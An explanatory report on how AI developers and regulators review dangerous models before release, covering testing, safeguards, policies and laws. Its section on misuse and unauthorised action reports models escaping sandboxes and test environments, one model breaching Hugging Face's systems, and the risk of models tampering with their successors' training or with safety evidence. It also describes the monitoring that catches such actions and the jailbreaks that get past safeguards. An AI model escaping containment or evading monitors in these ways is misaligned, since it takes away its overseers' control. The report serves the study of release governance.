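# Reviewing a dangerous AI model before release: independent assessment, human rights review, access controls, staged release and non-release

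## What a release review is and what it can decide

A release review is a structured examination that ends in a decision on whether an AI developer makes a model available, to whom and on what conditions. A developer needs one when tests show that a finished model could help cause large-scale harm, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws or by helping someone make a biological weapon. The options are to publish the model, sell access to it, give it to a few users or keep it in-house. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to about 50 partner organisations instead of the public, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

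Developers and regulators have their own names for parts of this work. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. OpenAI writes one report on what a model can do and another on how well its protections work, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In the European Union, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP.

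### Capabilities, weights and safeguards

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm. Developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

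Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves helpful and harmful ends. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that AI which is good at finding software flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". Much of the difficulty of a release decision comes from this overlap, because a developer that keeps the skill from attackers also keeps it from defenders who would use it to repair the flaws.

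Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. With hosted access, people use a model that runs on computers the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can limit and monitor use or withdraw access. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model.

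A safeguard is any measure that makes a released model harder to misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists two that act on the model itself (filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and further training afterwards) and two that act on its use (monitoring and access control). A classifier, a widely used safeguard, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

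Classifiers and the jailbreaks used against them both keep improving, so a safeguard that worked last spring may not work now. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an in-house method at least as good as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with what outsiders had found in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

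### From open weights to no use at all

Developers have more options than releasing a model as "open" or "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) builds on that scale to reject the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list seven levels. They distinguish, for instance, between people who can only chat with a model through an app, people who can build it into their own software, and people who can also train it further. A review of a model with a dangerous capability can have the following outcomes, ordered roughly from loosest to strictest.

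| Outcome | What it means | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, change it and run it out of the developer's sight. | No |
| General hosted access | Anyone can use the model through an app or from their own software, with no special protection against the dangerous capability. | Yes, for future use |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone can use the model, but refusals, classifiers or account checks stand between the user and the dangerous capability. | Yes, for future use |
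| Trusted access | Vetted users get the model with fewer safeguards. Everyone else gets a more restricted version, or nothing. | Yes, user by user |
| Staged release | The developer widens access in planned steps and checks the results before each new step. | Yes, until a step that publishes the weights |
| Internal use only | Only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. | Yes, in either direction |
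| No use at all | The developer stops running the model, or stops training it. | Yes |

The last two rows are forms of non-release, a decision not to make the model available outside the company, either temporarily or permanently. For example, OpenAI recently held back GPT-6.1 Astra, in autumn 2026. Complete disuse is rarer, and developers tend to apply it only in part. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that in August 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and left many internal jobs involving a model called Astra switched off until it could move them to more secure systems.

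Staged release doesn't fit neatly into the ranking, because it is more a sequence of the other outcomes than a separate level. A developer may start with a handful of testers and finish with open weights, or release successively larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that developers first offer hosted access, to trusted partners or the public, and publish the weights only if they are by then confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a version in which outside auditors and expert testers get the model before the general public. Developers can also combine outcomes. Anthropic's standing protections against weapons misuse, for example, apply classifiers to ordinary users but exempt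 some trusted users.

Only publishing the weights, the first row of the table, is strictly irreversible. Websites that host published weights can take them down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a stored or reposted copy. The developer also can't make anyone install a later fix. With hosted access, the developer can update or shut down every running copy.

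Withdrawing a model ends future use but does not recall what users have already obtained, including answers that a rival may have used to train its own model. Just Security gives this practice, known as distillation, as one reason Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American ones within months. If a model's weights are stolen, any outcome in the table becomes close to an open-weight release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. In a lesser breach, at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

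A developer with little evidence about a model's risks has a reason to start with strict limits, because it can loosen access to a hosted model later but can never tighten access to a model after releasing its weights. This does not determine how strict the limits should be or how long they should last.

### What a full review contains

Existing rules and company policies overlap a good deal. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. METR, an evaluation group, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found further shared elements, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of internal and external oversight. A review that could support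 a decision on a dangerous model needs eight parts.

1. A statement of the threats: who could do what harm with the model, and by what route. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to give the criteria by which the company picked the threats it examined. Testers who lack such a statement may measure the wrong thing very well.

2. Independent tests of capabilities and of safeguards. These are two kinds of test, and OpenAI reports on them separately for good reason: a capability test tells a developer how much damage an unprotected model could do, while a safeguard test tells it how hard the protections are to get past. The threat statement supplies neither number. Nor does a good result last, and OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

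3. An assessment of the developer's own security. Someone who steals the weights has no need of a jailbreak, so even perfect safeguard results leave this risk where it was.

4. A human rights impact review, which examines whose rights the system could harm, how severely, and what would prevent or repair the harm. Capability tests measure what an attacker gains. They do not identify the people who bear the cost, and some harms to rights involve no attacker at all.

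5. A comparison of release options. Test results describe a danger without showing which constraint would reduce it most at the least cost to legitimate users.

6. A named decision-maker. Evidence can point both ways, and somebody has to be answerable for the call. At Anthropic that is the chief executive together with a designated Responsible Scaling Officer; at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

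7. A written record. A decision-maker's word that the evidence was good enough gives nobody else a way to check it, whether a board member, a regulator or the same company a year later.

8. Conditions for changing course. The record fixes the reasoning as it stood on one day. OpenAI therefore undertakes to write down, along with its justification, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold".

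Companies and governments disagree most about the fourth part. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues likewise focus on risks from frontier AI capabilities and leave human rights, fairness and privacy largely to other assessments. The European Commission, by contrast, counts risks to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must assess, along with weapons and loss of control, according to a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A developer that reviews only catastrophic risks can therefore satisfy its own policy and still miss a risk that a European regulator expects it to examine.

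Current release reviews are weakest on independence. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements that month with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems. Anthropic calls full external review of its Risk Reports an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

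Some developers want the written record to grow into a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power rely on. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects commercial pressure to settle the doubtful cases, and companies to carry on as before with a stamp of approval. OpenAI partly concedes the premise by calling safety cases something to aspire to. The objection is strong against any review that claims to prove safety, but weaker against one that a company uses to find reasons for holding back, because a failed safeguard test or an unexplained incident can justify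 a stricter outcome without any proof about safety in general.

### Misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model

A dangerous model can do harm in two ways. A person can misuse it, or the model can take actions that nobody with authority over it asked for. Researchers discuss such unauthorised action as misalignment, which is a model's tendency to act against human intentions, and as loss of control, the extreme case in which people can no longer direct the model or shut it down. Anthropic and OpenAI both set separate thresholds for unauthorised action, although OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

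The two problems respond to different constraints. With misuse, the harmful intention comes from the user, so a developer can vet users, watch accounts and block requests. Those measures do little to stop a model from overstepping while it works on a permitted task for an honest user. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, whereas control of a model depends on careful training, the ability to inspect its inner workings, and whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

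Withholding a model from the public protects strongly against misuse but much less against unauthorised action by the model itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment where the company was running it. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that an early version of Mythos Preview also escaped a secured test environment during internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. A model used internally could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether it is safe.

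The constraints that do apply are containment, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour, and they have to be in place before release is considered. After its summer incidents, OpenAI isolated higher-risk internal work more thoroughly from the internet and extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Because this monitoring does not protect anyone from malicious customers, that level of computing use suggests that OpenAI now takes the danger from the model itself seriously.

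A single review just before release comes too late for some of the risk. Westover makes this objection to any scheme that only blocks deployments, and adds that thieves could take a company's research ideas even if it never built a dangerous model. Company practice has moved some way toward earlier precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, each with its own precautions. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", regardless of the company's later plans for it.

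Release increases the risk that a model will take unauthorised actions, because more copies run in more places with less supervision. Anthropic vetted the organisations that received Mythos Preview, which addresses the risk that one of them would use it against others. It still warned them not to run the model unsupervised where its actions could cause damage that is hard to undo.

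## Who must hold a review, when it starts and who can stop a release

An AI developer may have to review a model before release under its own policy, a law, or a promise to a government. In the United States, developers still decide most releases under their own policies. State laws require companies to publish their reasoning, and the federal agreements are voluntary. The European Commission has more power, since it can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market.

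### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties precautions to capability thresholds. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes such policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires scheduled Risk Reports and an analysis to accompany a major public launch. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, either from misaligned behaviour or from automating research. Staff specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment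 is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, the decision moves up to the board and the trust, which must both approve the report. This stricter requirement is sensible because every company in a race can argue that its competitors are already doing the same thing.

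For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so crossing a threshold has weaker consequences than a reader might expect. For example, it recommends that any developer of a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. For its own models, Anthropic promises to extend its existing weapons protections to more kinds of request and to share policy recommendations with governments.

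Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. In the first situation, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained catastrophic risk, but it has not yet matched their protections. In the more likely case of a close race in which some companies have weak protections, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

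OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is firmer as written, because it makes safeguards a condition of deployment at the "High" threshold and of development at "Critical". In August 2026 the company applied the stricter rule to Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out critical hacking ability.

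The finding was preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not formally classified the model as Critical. Even so, besides the pauses already described, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's hacking ability before deployment. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for certain training and tests. A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger works better than one that requires proof, because it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

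The episode also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before it went to outsiders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions, and the internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review them. The company does not specify which decisions must go to either body.

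Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since 17 April, covers severe risks from the most capable models and uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must review and approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version better than the last, partly because it added capability levels to track and a stronger security standard. But it found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

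### Promises that changed

A company can change a policy it wrote for itself. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. In its current policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

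Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited the company with announcing the change openly but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

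Both arguments can be right. A pause by one company may achieve little, as Anthropic now believes. But Anthropic's promise to pause was useful to rivals and governments only if they expected the company to keep it even when doing so hurt its business. They now have less reason to expect that of its next promise.

An earlier dispute concerned AI Safety Levels, Anthropic's name for successive sets of protections. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without defining level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level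 4. Obsolete answered that the company had originally also promised detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching the threshold, and that the current policy had none.

Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document linked from its version history, where few people would find it. It has since kept a fuller public changelog, which helps people notice when the company weakens a promise but doesn't make it harder for the company to do so.

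The company has also reported smaller failures itself. The October 2024 entry in its public history of the policy lists several (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests in part by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

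Anthropic's revisions to its policy since February 2026 have strengthened scrutiny of its Risk Reports in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed the audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

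Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, the ability that worried Anthropic most. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas the policy does cover.

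So Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required. That speaks well of the people who decided, but it also means outsiders could not have held the company to any commitment had it chosen otherwise. OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for hacking ability, and a model like Mythos Preview would have raised the question of whether it met one.

### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they find. None of the three laws below requires a company to get a licence before it releases a model.

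| Law | In force | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
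| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | No approval before release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No approval before release; fines for violations |

The EU rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. A signatory sets out in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and commits to continue developing or releasing a model only if the risk stays within those limits. The company itself judges whether it does and reports that judgement to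 the EU's AI Office.

If a company's judgement proves wrong, the Commission can use its strongest power, under Article 93 of the Act, to require the company to restrict access to a model, withdraw the model or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power works best on hosted models, because an order cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

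SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It legally requires these large developers to follow the safety frameworks they have published. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and its Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond them. The separation makes sense because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and rely on computing thresholds that the companies' policies do not need. But it also means that California may not be able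 to enforce a promise in a company's best-known safety policy.

New York's law resembles California's and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois acted in early 2026 with SB 315. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

### Agreements with the US government

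The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, reached testing agreements with developers. These agreements are voluntary and do not amount to a licensing system. The Trump administration issued an executive order on 2 June, and a framework for testing models' hacking ability followed in August. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental move towards a greater government role but called for more. The government also has older powers that can affect a release, and it applied an export-control order to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

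On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
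2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about AI's risks.

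The accord's main contribution is to commit all the signatories, at least publicly, to outside scrutiny during training as well as at launch. But an auditor who finds a serious fault can only report it to the board committee. If the directors decide to release the model anyway, the accord gives nobody the authority to stop them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

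### Why a review at launch is too late

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company formally announced it. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to examine a model's alignment before making it widely available inside the company. An early version passed, and employees got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card and its decision to restrict the model on 7 April.

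A review held only at launch would have missed those six weeks. They mattered because the system card describes problematic actions by early internal versions and acknowledges problems in Anthropic's safety processes that came to light after internal use began. The 24-hour review was better than none, but it was short for a model that represented, in Anthropic's words, "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases". Passing it could not establish how the model would behave over weeks of real work.

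Anthropic considers internal use the more likely setting for catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, yet its policy's formal 30-day deadline for internal models runs only from the date Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks. Employees may have been using the model for some time by then. If Anthropic puts a model into internal use between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable, but only after the decision has taken effect.

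According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has since added a longer waiting period of 14 days before a new model that advances the frontier can be used internally to help develop later ones, except in safety work. The wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, by giving people time to study the model first.

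OpenAI's three-stage system is more general because it requires a safety review before employees can use a model for any practical work. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, saying it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. This protects people outside the company before there is a finished model to review.

Some laws also require companies to report to officials before launch. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the EU's computing threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither duty lets officials block internal use, but through both they learn about a powerful model before the public can use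 it.

Developers should review a model at least three times: before training it in an environment where an escape could do damage, before staff use it widely, and before outsiders get it. The last review can build on evidence from the earlier ones, but it can't replace them.

### A regulator that can block releases

In a June essay, Amodei proposed giving the US government the power it lacks under the accord, by regulating the most capable models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government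 could block or reverse the release.

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the idea to earlier stages. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step as well as a commercial release. Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-like access to work inside the companies, an arrangement Anthropic has already begun. The 14-day wait before a new model can help build the next one would become a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

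Anthropic's own policy supplies an argument for this. A company that fears losing ground to less careful rivals will not promise to stop alone, but a regulator can make them all stop. In the policy, Anthropic says that third parties with authority over every relevant developer are probably the best way to carry out its industry recommendations.

Amodei concedes two standard objections to regulation: regulators often lack the knowledge to make complicated trade-offs well, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. For those reasons, Anthropic backed only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei argues that the case changed once Mythos Preview showed that the cybersecurity dangers were real, and that limiting the blocking power to four specific risks keeps it from expanding. His argument is more convincing for hacking, where testers have concrete results,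 than for loss of control, where even the developers call most of their thresholds exploratory or struggle to define them.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. Quoted in Freedom Bunker, he calls it a single point of failure and complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. The June proposal calls for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay doesn't describe them. A law would have to specify them, for instance by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Without such limits, an administration could hold back a company's model for reasons unrelated to safety.

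Le Pogam also argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. A computing threshold would spare most small firms, at least until they tried to train a model large enough to compete with the leaders. The cost of testing would then be a heavier burden for them than for Anthropic or Google. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

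Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to that September essay by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic from designing the rules, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions with the companies. If anything, it strengthens the case for an outside authority.

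Others doubt that the standards would be high enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for the systems that companies are trying to build. If a regulator used current practice as its benchmark, a company could meet the official standard with inadequate practices and then cite its certificate as proof of safety. Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum, which leaves room for a stricter law.

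Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer, because a US regulator could not block a Chinese release. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it delayed the next model by the same amount of time. The actual loss might be smaller, since the wait would restrict only the new model's work on its successors and people could continue other research. Amodei would pair the limits with export controls on China and talks with the Chinese government about AI safety. If those failed, the regulator would face the same dilemma that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

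## Independent testing of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A company or regulator deciding whether to hold a model back needs evidence that does not come only from the developer. Independent assessors, such as government institutes, audit firms or research groups, run their own tests and sometimes check the developer's reasoning against its internal records.

### How to test a model

Testers start by breaking the threat into a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. A model that is very good at one step is little use to an attacker who gets stuck on the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its hacking tests around such chains. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks with machines and flaws arranged in a sequence that begins when an intruder first gets network access. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed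 an average of 22, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed an average of 16. For biological weapons, the chain runs from choosing an agent through production to release, and much of it is laboratory work that a computer test can't reproduce.

Next, the tester needs a version of the model without its safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only". A refusal from the public version could look like a lack of ability, and someone who steals the weights or finds a good jailbreak won't face those refusals. Only the developer can supply the helpful-only version of a hosted model, so an outside assessor depends on the company's cooperation from the start. Testing an unprotected model also carries risks. Anthropic has strengthened its test environments after incidents there and temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic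 Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Testers must also give the model the tools and time to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. They connect it to search engines or specialist programs through a scaffold, software that lets it work through a long task in steps. The choice of scaffold can change a test's conclusion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make code run faster, and a 200-fold speed-up counts as equivalent to eight hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. The computing budget also matters. AISI plots a model's progress against the number of tokens it uses (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and has let leading models use up to 100 million.

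A score means little unless the tester knows what people can do without the model. Anthropic compares its models with experts, with people who have only the internet, and with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. The 2023 baseline guards against the common mistake of judging each model harmless because it is only slightly better than the last. But it does not measure marginal risk, because attackers can already use newer tools. A release review therefore needs to compare the model with both the tools of 2023 and those available today.

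Safeguards need separate tests, which have to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Anthropic recommends both measurements, and also testing with long conversations, because people often extract dangerous information by escalating gradually. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the model's classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the classifiers became better at recognising legitimate work or more lenient. Only determined attempts to get past them can settle that.

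A restricted release makes such attempts harder to organise. Anthropic based its jailbreak bounties and monitoring for malicious users on its generally available models because few people had access to Mythos Preview. Some of the evidence for Mythos Preview's safeguards therefore came from other models.

### Automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials

Automated tests give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results by computer. They are quick enough to repeat on every version of a model, so they are good for spotting changes. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, provided the testers did a good job of eliciting it. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may answer virology questions well and still give poor advice on a real project. Small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options,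 can also alter the result.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judge what they got. They can recognise a plan that looks plausible but would fail. Their judgements are subjective, though, and few people are qualified to make them. Anthropic's chemical weapons assessment of Mythos Preview relied on two experts. Several of Anthropic's biology experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, and one of them warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

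An uplift trial compares people who use the model with people who don't. It comes closest to measuring how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, which reviewers need to know before release. These trials are slow and expensive, so the groups are small. The participants are volunteers or paid professionals with no wish to hurt anyone, and in weapons research they usually write a plan instead of carrying it out.

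### Mythos Preview and biological weapons

Before April 2026, Anthropic used all three methods to test whether Mythos Preview crossed either of its two weapons thresholds. The lower threshold concerns known weapons in the hands of people with basic training. The higher one concerns significantly helping capable teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For most tests, Anthropic had set a level beyond which it would consider the result notable.

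| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Mark set by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, automated | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images, automated | 0.574 | 0.221, the experts' average |
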